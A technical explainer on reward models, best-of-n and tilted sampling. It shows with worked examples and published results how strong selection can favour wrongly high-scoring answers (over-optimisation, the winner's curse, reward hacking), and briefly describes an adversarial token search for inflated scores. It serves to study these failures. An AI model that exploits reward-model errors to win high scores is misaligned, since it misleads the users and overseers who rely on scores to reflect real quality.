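# Reward-model score distributions and what they tell us about best-of-n and tilted sampling

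## Reward models, best-of-n and tilted sampling

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, some much better than others. A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score (S), which is meant to predict how much people would like that response. Developers mainly use the scores either to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses or, without changing the model, to choose which of several sampled responses to show the user. Either way, they assume that a higher score goes with a better response. Selection depends most on the highest scores, so a reward model that is right about ordinary responses can still lead to poor choices if it is wrong about the few it scores highest.

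### How developers train a reward model

Most reward models learn from comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the preferred summary tended to get the higher number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, collected comparisons faster by having labelers rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

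The method has changed little since then. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains reward models that start from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and convert its internal state at the end of the response into one number. It also trains generative reward models, a newer kind that writes a critique of the response and then derives a score from the critique.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

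P(people prefer response a to response b) = σ(S(a) − S(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that people prefer a. The chance is 73% if a scores one point higher, 88% for two points and 95% for three. Training minimises the average of −log σ(S(preferred) − S(rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair with a two-point gap has a loss of 0.13 if the scores put it in the right order and 2.13 if they put it in the wrong order, so mistakes with large gaps dominate the average. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

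The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) writes it as C(x), where x is the prompt, and notes that all reward models that differ only by such a constant fit the data equally well. If an answer to a tax question scores 5 and a poem about autumn scores 2, we can't conclude that the tax answer is better for its prompt than the poem is for its own, because the tax answer may be the worst in its pool.

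Developers recentre reward-model scores, but this does not make them fully comparable across prompts. The InstructGPT team added a bias so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but the same bias applies to every prompt, so the offsets between prompts remain. *Helping or Herding?* instead adds a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. It does this to combine several reward models, because the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless when each model has its own offsets. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar centring term for the same reason. Even with this penalty, zero means roughly "midway between the responses in a typical training pair for this kind of prompt", which is a different level of quality for an easy prompt and a hard one.

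If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were compared. Two teams could therefore ask the same people about the same prompts and end up with different reward models because they sampled different responses.

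### Three ways to select with a score

Best-of-n, the simplest method, draws n responses from the base model (the language model before any selection), scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no further training, and n is the only setting.

Tilted sampling changes the probabilities instead. If the base model produces response y with probability P(y), the tilted distribution gives it probability

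P(y) · exp(λS(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of P(y) · exp(λS(y)) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows the probability piles up on the top-scoring responses. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the arbitrary constant does no harm here, provided that the tilting happens within one prompt.

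This distribution is the exact answer to a natural question: how high can the average score go without moving too far from the base model? The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, in units called nats. Among all distributions q over responses, the tilted one maximises

(average score under q) − KL(q ‖ P) / λ

For any q, this quantity equals (log Z − KL(q ‖ tilted)) / λ. Z does not depend on q, and KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the quantity is largest only when q is the tilted distribution.

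Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has the same aim. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser to maximise the score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. They wanted the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto one style of output, and to keep it near the kind of text that the reward model had seen in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the optimum of that objective, which is the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. A training run moves towards this optimum but may not reach it.

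Nobody can sample directly from the tilted distribution of a real language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Soft best-of-n approximates it by drawing n responses and picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(λS). With a very large λ this becomes best-of-n, and with λ at zero it returns an ordinary draw from the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, proves that for a fixed λ it approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, with a KL gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It cannot return a response that was not among the n draws. With n = 2 and λ = 1, the picking rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

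Two of the papers define λ in opposite ways. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* divides the score by λ, so a large λ means weak selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the score by λ, and this report does the same.

### Five answers to one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Why do we have leap years?" and the base model can give only five answers. A says that February is short. B says that leap years keep the calendar right. C explains that the Earth takes about 365¼ days to orbit the Sun. D gives the same explanation as C and adds that most century years are not leap years. E is long and polished but wrong, because it attributes leap years to the gradual slowing of the Earth's spin, which is the reason for leap seconds. True quality (R) is the rating careful readers give an answer, on the same scale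 as the reward model's scores.

| | Base model | Score (S) | True quality (R) | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 | Tilted, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 1.2 | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 2.0 | 28% | 0% | 18% |
| D | 15% | 3 | 3.0 | 40% | 4% | 36% |
| E | 5% | 4 | 1.0 | 19% | 96% | 33% |
| Average score | 1.35 | | | 2.64 | 3.96 | 2.85 |
| Average true quality | 1.35 | | | 2.11 | 1.08 | 1.89 |

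The percentages show how often each method returns each answer, rounded to whole numbers. The reward model puts the first four answers in the right order and gives them nearly the right scores. Its one bad mistake is scoring E too high. Bradley–Terry predicts from the scores that people would choose E over D 73% of the time, but the careful readers would do so only 12% of the time.

If best-of-4 draws answers A, B, D and E, it returns E because E has the highest score, even though D is two points better. With the same draws, soft best-of-4 with λ = 1 returns E about 70% of the time and D about 26%, so it sometimes avoids this mistake. Without E, best-of-4 would have returned D. Best-of-4 does well on average because E is rare enough that four draws usually don't include it, but 64 draws almost always will.

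With λ = 1, the objective behind tilted sampling is average score minus KL divergence. For the same numbers, this comes to 1.35 for the base model, 2.04 for best-of-4, 1.17 for best-of-64 and 2.12 for the tilted distribution, which is the highest value any method could reach. The tilted distribution still has lower true quality than best-of-4 because the score is wrong about E.

If E's score rises from 4 to 6 and the other scores stay the same, the order of the answers does not change, so best-of-4 and best-of-64 return each answer as often as before, and their average true quality stays the same. Under tilted sampling, E's share rises from 33% to 78%, and average true quality drops to 1.29, below that of the base model. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in general in *Whether or Where?*, while tilted sampling also uses their size and spacing.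 *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes best-of-n as itself a tilt when scores never tie, with the logarithm of a response's rank (the share of responses that score no higher) in place of its score and n − 1 in place of λ. A badly stretched score scale can therefore make tilted sampling much worse without affecting best-of-n, but a bad answer ranked at the top hurts both.

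### Over-optimisation and the winner's curse

As n grows in the example, the average score keeps rising, from 1.35 at n = 1 towards 4. Average true quality rises to a peak of 2.17 at n = 6, falls to 1.85 by n = 16 and eventually drops below its level with no selection. This is over-optimisation, in which stronger selection raises the score while true quality falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same pattern in another exact five-output model, where best-of-n raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10.

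Overoptimisation also occurs when people judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of summarisers to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to the labelers. With more optimisation, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their choices.

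Part of the trouble is the winner's curse, a term from auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Khalaf and colleagues apply the idea to best-of-n. The example shows that the curse can occur without a general bias towards high scores. The error (ε), meaning score minus true quality, averages exactly zero over the base model's answers, but about half a point over the answers that best-of-4 returns and nearly three points over those that best-of-64 returns.

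The winner's curse differs from over-optimisation because it does not by itself make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score is true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true quality. The score overstates quality, but picking the higher-scoring response is still always the right choice. Quality falls only if the errors at high scores are worse than this case allows, as they are with E.

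### What "true quality" can mean

So far, true quality has meant what careful readers would judge it to be. Published experiments use names such as "true reward" or "ground truth" for at least three different targets, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Human preference, the original target, is imprecise. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They were also told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A reward model that matched the training labels perfectly would therefore still have missed the evaluation target in some cases.

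Human labels are expensive, so many experiments replace them with scores from a second reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat those scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a large gold model to label the training pairs for smaller reward models, then measured how much error the smaller models introduced into selection. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a fixed gold model to evaluate 8,192 responses per prompt, which would be too expensive with human labelers. These experiments measure only how one model's scores differ from another's, so they can't detect errors that both models share, such as overrating polished nonsense.

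For mathematics and code, a third option is verified correctness, where a program checks the final answer or runs the tests. Gui and colleagues use it on two sets of maths problems, among others, with R equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also separates correct from incorrect answers, treating their scores as two distributions and examining which one supplies the highest scores. Such a check is consistent and unaffected by style, but it covers only what it was built to test, so a clear solution and a muddled one count the same if both end in the right number.

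The leap-year answers are judged differently depending on the target. A checker that tests for the quarter-day explanation passes both C and D, though careful readers rate D a full point higher. By that check, 35% of the base model's answers are correct, compared with 68% for best-of-4 and 4% for best-of-64. Hurried labelers or a gold reward model that favors longer answers might rate E highest, in which case the same best-of-64 run would count as a success.

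## Drawing and reading a score distribution

The leap-year table was easy to read because it listed every answer with its probability. A real model can write far more answers than anyone could list, so we estimate its score distribution from a sample. We draw many responses to one prompt, score them all and look at how the scores spread out, especially near the top. This takes little work because it needs no quality labels. Without those labels, though, it can't show whether the high-scoring responses are good, only what scores are available for selection.

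### Drawing the responses

1. Choose prompts like the ones the system will get in use.
2. For each prompt, draw K responses from the model you will deploy, with the same system prompt, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next word).
3. Keep refusals, duplicates and answers that hit the length limit, because selection will meet them too.
4. Score every response, and store the score at full precision next to the text.
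5. Analyse each prompt separately, and only then compare the results across prompts.

Step 2 matters because a score distribution depends on the model that writes the responses as much as on the reward model. At a low temperature, the leap-year model might produce almost nothing but answers A and B, and someone looking at that sample would have no warning of E. Published experiments use different temperatures. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* samples at temperature 1, whereas *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) samples its reference responses at 0.7 and also cuts off the least likely words. Either choice is fine for an experiment, but the resulting distribution may not hold for a product that uses the other.

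### Why each prompt needs its own analysis

Suppose a base model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard prompt 10% of the time. Scores average 5 on the easy prompt and 1 on the hard one, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. Within each prompt, correct and incorrect responses have the same score distribution. The reward model is therefore useless for selection, because best-of-n returns a correct answer 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% of the time on the hard one for any n.

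Merging 1,000 responses to each prompt gives a very different impression:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average score, correct | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Average score, incorrect | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Chance that a correct response outscores an incorrect one | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The merged column makes the reward model look excellent mostly because one prompt is easier than the other. The merged variance is 5, and the gap between the two prompt averages accounts for 4 of it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call this fraction, here 80%, the between-prompt variance share.

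Differences between prompts can still be informative. In the human ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, 26% of the variance also lay between prompts. They kept the top-scoring 30% of all responses to all prompts, as a developer might when filtering training data. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately sampled responses to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. It also lowered the average human rating of the selection for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who filters across prompts therefore has reason to keep the differences between them. Best-of-n and tilted sampling choose among responses to a single prompt, so those differences can't improve their selections.

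Merging scores from different prompts also distorts the tail. Suppose that scores on two prompts follow normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3. Neither prompt has a heavy tail, yet the merged sample has nearly five times as many scores more than three standard deviations from the mean as a normal distribution would. Real prompts do differ in spread. *BEACON* (2025), which studies when to stop sampling, shows that both the mean and the variance of a Nemotron reward model's scores change from prompt to prompt.

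### What to compute for each prompt

The mean score for a prompt is a useful baseline for measuring how far selection raises the score on that prompt. It means little by itself because the reward model's scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant.

The variance and its square root, the standard deviation, measure how widely the scores spread. In tilted sampling, the standard deviation also determines how strongly a given λ favors high-scoring responses. With λ = 1, a one-standard-deviation lead in score multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7 if the standard deviation is 1, and by about 400 if it is 6. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares reward models' scores for single-token answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and finds striking differences in scale and range. A λ that works well with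 one reward model may therefore be far too strong for another.

Skewness is the average of ((S − mean) / standard deviation)³. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive if a few responses score far above the rest, and negative if a few score far below. In the leap-year example it is 0.53, and it rises to 1.39 when E's score goes from 4 to 6. That change hurt tilted sampling but did not affect best-of-n, so high positive skewness is mainly a warning for tilted sampling. A good reward model can also produce high skewness, because it may need to separate the best responses widely. A few extreme scores can dominate skewness, so the plots are worth checking too.

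A normal Q–Q plot compares the whole pool with a normal distribution by plotting the i-th lowest of the K scores against the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability (i − 0.5)/K. If the scores are normal, the points lie close to a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation. If the right-hand end bends upwards, the highest scores are further out than a normal distribution predicts. If it flattens, the scores are reaching an upper limit or have a short upper tail. An upward bend doesn't prove that the tail is heavy, because an exponential distribution has a fatter tail than a normal one and still counts as light-tailed.

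A log-survival plot shows how quickly the upper tail falls off. For each score s, it shows the natural logarithm of the share of responses that score above s. An exponential tail gives a straight downward line. A lighter tail gives a curve that steepens as s grows. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is −1.8 at one standard deviation above the mean, −3.8 at two and −6.6 at three. A heavier tail gives a curve that flattens. Some papers use an exponential Q–Q plot instead, which shows the same information with the score on the vertical axis, so a heavy tail steepens the curve and a light one flattens it.

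The Hill estimator puts a number on tail heaviness. Take the k highest scores and average the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score down, the (k+1)-th highest:

H = (1/k) · [log(S₁/Sₖ₊₁) + … + log(Sₖ/Sₖ₊₁)]

If the share of responses scoring above s falls like s^(−α), then H estimates 1/α. Analysts usually plot H for many values of k. A plateau above zero suggests a heavy, power-law tail, while a steady drift towards zero as k shrinks suggests a light tail.

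The Hill estimator suits reward models badly because it uses ratios of scores, and reward-model scores have no natural zero. If the four highest scores are 8, 6, 5 and 4, then H for k = 3 is 0.44. Adding 10 to every score cuts H to 0.15 but only shifts a log-survival plot sideways. Subtracting the prompt's median score first makes the estimate independent of any constant added to the scores, although the median is itself an arbitrary choice of zero.

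In *BEACON*, scores for one prompt are often close to normal, but some prompts give mostly high scores with a few outliers. These outliers can distort the mean and variance when they are estimated from only a handful of draws.

### Ties and coarse scores

Many developers use a language model as a judge, asking it to rate each response with a digit. A pool of 1,000 responses then has only a few distinct scores, and most of the tail diagnostics stop working. The Q–Q plot becomes a staircase, the log-survival plot ends at the top score, and the Hill estimator reflects only the rating scale, since bounded scores cannot have a heavy tail. Reporting the share of responses at each score, especially the highest, is more useful.

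Suppose a judge gives the top mark to 30% of responses. Eight draws will include at least one of them 94% of the time. With larger n, best-of-n is little more than a random pick from the top-mark responses, provided it breaks ties at random. Drawing 64 responses instead of 16 brings almost no further gain. It also does almost no further harm, because bad responses that get the top mark make up the same share of the winners. If the software instead returns the first top-mark response in the list, and somebody has sorted the list by length or put the correct answers first, the measured quality reflects that order. The *Poolwise* protocol requires a tie rule that ignores the quality labels.

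Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use two common methods to get finer scores from a judge. For open models, they take the expected digit, so a response scores 3.6 if the judge gives a 60% probability to "4" and 40% to "3". For two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, they average ten sampled ratings, which allows 41 different scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaging breaks many ties, but some of the new differences are due to chance, and best-of-n will favour responses whose sampled ratings happened to be too high.

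Reward models with continuous outputs can produce ties too. Many run in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625, so scores in that range can take only 128 different values. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three reward models in a 32-bit format on a second type of GPU, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.9996 or higher. Rounding on that scale hardly affects an average over many responses, but it can create a tie at the top of a large pool. Identical texts also tie, but it makes no difference which copy wins, so ties between different texts are best counted separately.

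### Early measurements of the tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can let the average score grow without limit while quality stays at the base model's level. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Their measurements are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how to combine the diagnostics.

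Kwa and colleagues first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), each token chosen uniformly at random. The Pythia-based model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's were harder to interpret. The histogram leaned slightly to the right, the normal Q–Q plot showed a tail heavier than normal, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated over the rest. Kwa and colleagues call the overall result ambiguous, though they consider the Hill plot consistent with a light tail. A true value of 0.20 would mean a power law with α = 5, which is heavy-tailed, so the Hill plot doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

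Next, they had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens at temperature 1, and scored them with Starling. This time the diagnostics were mostly consistent with a light tail. The scores were skewed to the left and approximately normal, the exponential plot bent downwards, and the Hill plot never reached a plateau. Kwa and colleagues give this result more weight than the one on random tokens because a chat model is a more realistic base model. However, each text started from five random tokens, so the sample is not a pool of answers to one prompt. Merging texts with different starting points tends to make tails look heavier, so the merging probably didn't produce the light tail. But with about one text per starting point, the sample could easily have missed a heavy tail that occurs only on a few prompts.

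Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which others had developed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. It repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds on 133-token inputs, the best score was only 2.24, and Llama's probability of writing that input was about e^(−1340). A model that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would be 13.35 nats from Llama in KL divergence, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. With a heavy tail, a small divergence could produce a large rise. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out a heavier tail elsewhere.

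### Which distributions fit

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada tested newer reward models on much larger pools. They used six reward models to score an existing dataset, which has 10,000 responses to each problem and covers 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. For Pythia-12B's answers to MATH benchmark problems, they fitted nine families of distributions to the scores of correct and incorrect responses separately. They checked each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit, giving extra weight to both tails. A fit passes if the test finds no significant mismatch.

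The table gives the pass rates for two of the reward models, the 1.7B and 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3.

| Family | Upper tail | 1.7B, correct | 1.7B, incorrect | 8B, correct | 8B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 45% | 23% | 41% | 9% |
| Skew-normal | light | 65% | 43% | 56% | 41% |
| Generalised normal | either | 60% | 45% | 62% | 28% |
| Student t | heavy | 44% | 27% | 42% | 9% |
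| Skew t | heavy | 56% | 35% | 50% | 34% |
| Johnson SU | heavy | 59% | 40% | 54% | 41% |
| Logistic | light | 38% | 13% | 31% | 2% |
| Laplace | light | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| Gumbel | light | 15% | 8% | 14% | 16% |

The paper's conclusion that such families can model real scores reasonably well is generous. If a family were exactly right, about 95% of its fits would pass a test at the usual 5% level, but no family in this table gets above 65%. For incorrect responses, even the best family fails more often than it passes. The normal distribution, which makes the mathematics of selection easiest, does especially badly on incorrect responses scored by the 8B model. Allowing for skewness improves the fit considerably.

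The results are much weaker evidence of how heavy the tails are. The light-tailed skew-normal family and the heavy-tailed Johnson SU family have pass rates within six percentage points of each other in every column. A heavy-tailed family can also closely match a light tail over the range of the data. The paper's other fit statistics suggest that a typical fit used only a few hundred scores, not the full 10,000, and such tests are less likely to detect a mismatch in a small sample.

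The upper part of a distribution may be simpler than the whole. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots Skywork scores for text that a small Llama model generated on questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The bulk of each distribution is skewed and often has several peaks, but a normal curve fitted only to the top 20% follows that part closely in all nine of the paper's additional examples. This supports using a normal tail to extrapolate a little beyond a sample, but gives weaker support for extrapolating much further, because most of the top 20% lies well below the scores that best-of-n returns at large n.

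### What the sample can't show

A pool of K responses gives almost no information about the top 1/K of the distribution. If the base model produces some kind of response with probability 1/K, a pool of that size misses it about 37% of the time. If a kind of response doesn't appear in the pool, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/K. If answer E in the leap-year example had a probability of one in 10,000 instead of 5%, a pool of 1,000 would miss it 90% of the time.

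For best-of-n, this limit roughly indicates how large the pool should be. The winner comes from the top 1/n of the distribution about 63% of the time, so the pool should include a decent number of responses from that region. With 1,000 responses, only about 16 fall in the top 1/64. Getting about 100 takes 6,400 responses per prompt, not far below the 8,192 and 10,000 that the largest experiments use.

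Tilted sampling can depend on responses that are unlikely to appear in any pool of practical size. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one response with a probability of one in a million and a score of 14. With λ = 1, that response has 42% of the probability in the tilted distribution. A pool of 10,000 responses would miss it 99% of the time, so soft best-of-n would almost never return it. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this protection, because training can gradually make rare responses common.

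Even knowing the score distribution exactly would leave the errors unknown. Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence for light-tailed errors, reasoning that heavy-tailed quality and heavy-tailed error would rarely cancel out. They accept that such cancellation is possible. For example, a medical assistant might occasionally give disastrous answers, so that true quality has a long lower tail, while the reward model gives those answers ordinary scores. The scores would look light-tailed even though the error on the disastrous answers is enormous. Light-tailed errors can also do damage if they are concentrated at the top of the score distribution, as with answer E.

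## Checking whether scores separate good responses from bad ones

To find out whether high scores go to good responses, we need to label each response in a prompt's pool as good or bad, then compare the score distributions of the two groups. The clearest case is a maths problem, where every response is either correct or incorrect.

### Rank accuracy

Rank accuracy is the probability that a correct response outscores an incorrect response to the same prompt, with ties counted as half. For one prompt, it is the average over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, where a pair counts as 1 if the correct response scores higher, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. Scores unrelated to correctness give 0.5 on average, and scores that always put correct responses first give 1. Rank accuracy is also called the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A prompt whose responses are all correct or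 all incorrect has no pairs to compare, so it is left out of the average across prompts.

Rank accuracy completely determines what best-of-2 does. Let p be the share of correct responses and A the rank accuracy. Both draws are correct with probability p². One is correct and the other incorrect with probability 2p(1 − p), and best-of-2 then returns the correct one with probability A. Its chance of returning a correct response is therefore

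p² + 2p(1 − p)A = p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

This is higher than p whenever A is above 0.5 (and p is neither 0 nor 1). For larger n, high rank accuracy does not guarantee an improvement. In the leap-year example, a checker that tests for the quarter-day explanation passes answers C and D. Both score above answers A and B, which make up 92% of the incorrect answers, but below E, which is also incorrect, so the rank accuracy is 92%. Best-of-2 raises the share of correct answers from 35% to 54%, but best-of-64 lowers it to 4%. Rank accuracy weights each incorrect answer by its probability under the base model, so E reduces it only slightly because the base model rarely produces E.

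If the scores of correct and incorrect responses both follow normal distributions, four numbers give the rank accuracy. Write μc and σc² for the mean and variance of the correct responses' scores, and μw and σw² for those of the wrong ones. The difference between a random correct score and a random wrong score is then also normal, with mean μc − μw and variance σc² + σw². The chance that it is positive is

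A = Φ((μc − μw) / √(σc² + σw²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Counting pairs is safer than using the formula because it doesn't assume that the score distributions have a particular shape. The estimate can still be imprecise when there are few responses. Ten correct and ten incorrect responses make 100 pairs, but these carry less information than 100 independent comparisons because the pairs share responses. If the true rank accuracy is 0.88, the standard error is about 0.08 with ten responses of each kind and about 0.025 with 100 of each.

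### How correct and incorrect responses score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports the four numbers for six reward models. The table shows them for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The last column gives the result of the normal formula.

| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, wrong | Variance, correct | Variance, wrong | Implied rank accuracy |
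|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 0.89 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 11 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.42 | −0.86 | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.84 |
| RAMO | −2.8 | −4 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 11 | 5.7 | 22 | 28 | 0.77 |

For Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, the means differ by 3.1 and the variances add to 7.2. The formula gives Φ(3.1 / 2.68) = Φ(1.16), or about 0.88. For RAMO, a reward model built on an 8B Llama model, it gives Φ(1.2 / 1.37) = Φ(0.87), or about 0.81. RAMO's negative scores don't affect the result, because the formula uses the difference between the means rather than the means themselves.

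These figures are only illustrative. The paper doesn't specify whether the statistics were calculated across the responses to all problems at once or for each problem and then averaged. Combining the problems could raise or lower the implied rank accuracy. The scores also aren't quite normally distributed. Skywork-Qwen-1.7B's scores have a skewness of −0.98 for correct answers and −0.77 for wrong ones, so both distributions have longer tails on the low side.

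Rank accuracy doesn't show how the variances affect the highest scores. Swapping Skywork-Qwen-1.7B's variances, 1.9 for correct answers and 5.3 for wrong ones, would leave its rank accuracy at 0.88, because the formula uses only their sum. If the scores are normally distributed with the reported variances, a correct answer is about four times as likely as a wrong one to score above 7, but only about a quarter as likely to score above 10. With the variances swapped, the correct answers' advantage would keep growing as the scores rose.

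The paper gives the same statistics for two sets of answers to MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems, which makes 18 combinations of reward model and answer set. Correct answers have the higher mean score in all 18. Wrong answers have the larger variance in 16, with both exceptions from Skywork-Qwen-4B on MATH. The larger variance makes sense because wrong answers range from a single arithmetic slip to complete nonsense. The normal formula gives lower rank accuracies on the MATH sets, between 0.67 and 0.79.

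The paper also compares the two groups problem by problem, which avoids the question of merging. The correct answers' mean is at least as high in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of cases, the wrong answers also have the larger variance. Under the normal model, selection in those cases helps at small n and hurts at large n, and the two means and variances give a rough estimate of where the change happens. In the remaining 11.1%, wrong answers score higher on average, so the normal formula puts rank accuracy below 0.5 and even best-of-2 picks correct answers less often than random sampling. An average over problems would hide these cases, which is a reason to look at how rank accuracy varies from prompt to prompt.

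### What the public benchmarks measure

Labelling a pool of responses takes work, so many developers start from a published benchmark. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs a preferred response with a rejected one for each of its chat, reasoning and safety prompts. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher, and random guessing gets 50%.

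*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder successor to RewardBench. In five of its six parts, the reward model sees one good response and three bad ones and has to score the good one highest, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, which matters because a reward model can look better than it is on prompts that were in its training data. The labelling method differs by subject. For example, two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate, programs checked whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and the team verified the maths answers by hand.

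This test requires a reward model to score the good response above all three bad ones, so accuracy on it is not the same as rank accuracy. If good and bad scores were normal with equal variances, a reward model with a rank accuracy of 0.88 would pick the good response about 74% of the time.

The sixth part, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is bigger than the spread among the right ones. The other five parts check only which response scores highest, which is what best-of-n uses. Ties also checks the spacing of scores, which matters for tilted sampling. It covers only 102 prompts, so the benchmark as a whole is much more informative about best-of-n than about tilted sampling.

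Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts best-of-n performance. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from one 8B model on seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best response. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it ranks the best few correctly, because the 113 models varied widely in quality and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The test also stopped at n = 16, where a rare answer like E would do limited damage.

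Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score that Malik and colleagues list, 84.1. It picked the right response 98% of the time when the bad ones were off-topic, but only 66% when the prompt contained a precise instruction. General-purpose language models used as judges scored somewhat lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so these scores are a poor guide to the best judges available now. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on the same benchmark but leaves out Ties, so its averages aren't directly comparable with these.

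The top scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the GSM8K table, where it has the lowest implied rank accuracy of the six models. The normal formula or the way the paper combined problems may explain part of this. Even so, a high rank on a general benchmark doesn't guarantee good separation on a particular pool.

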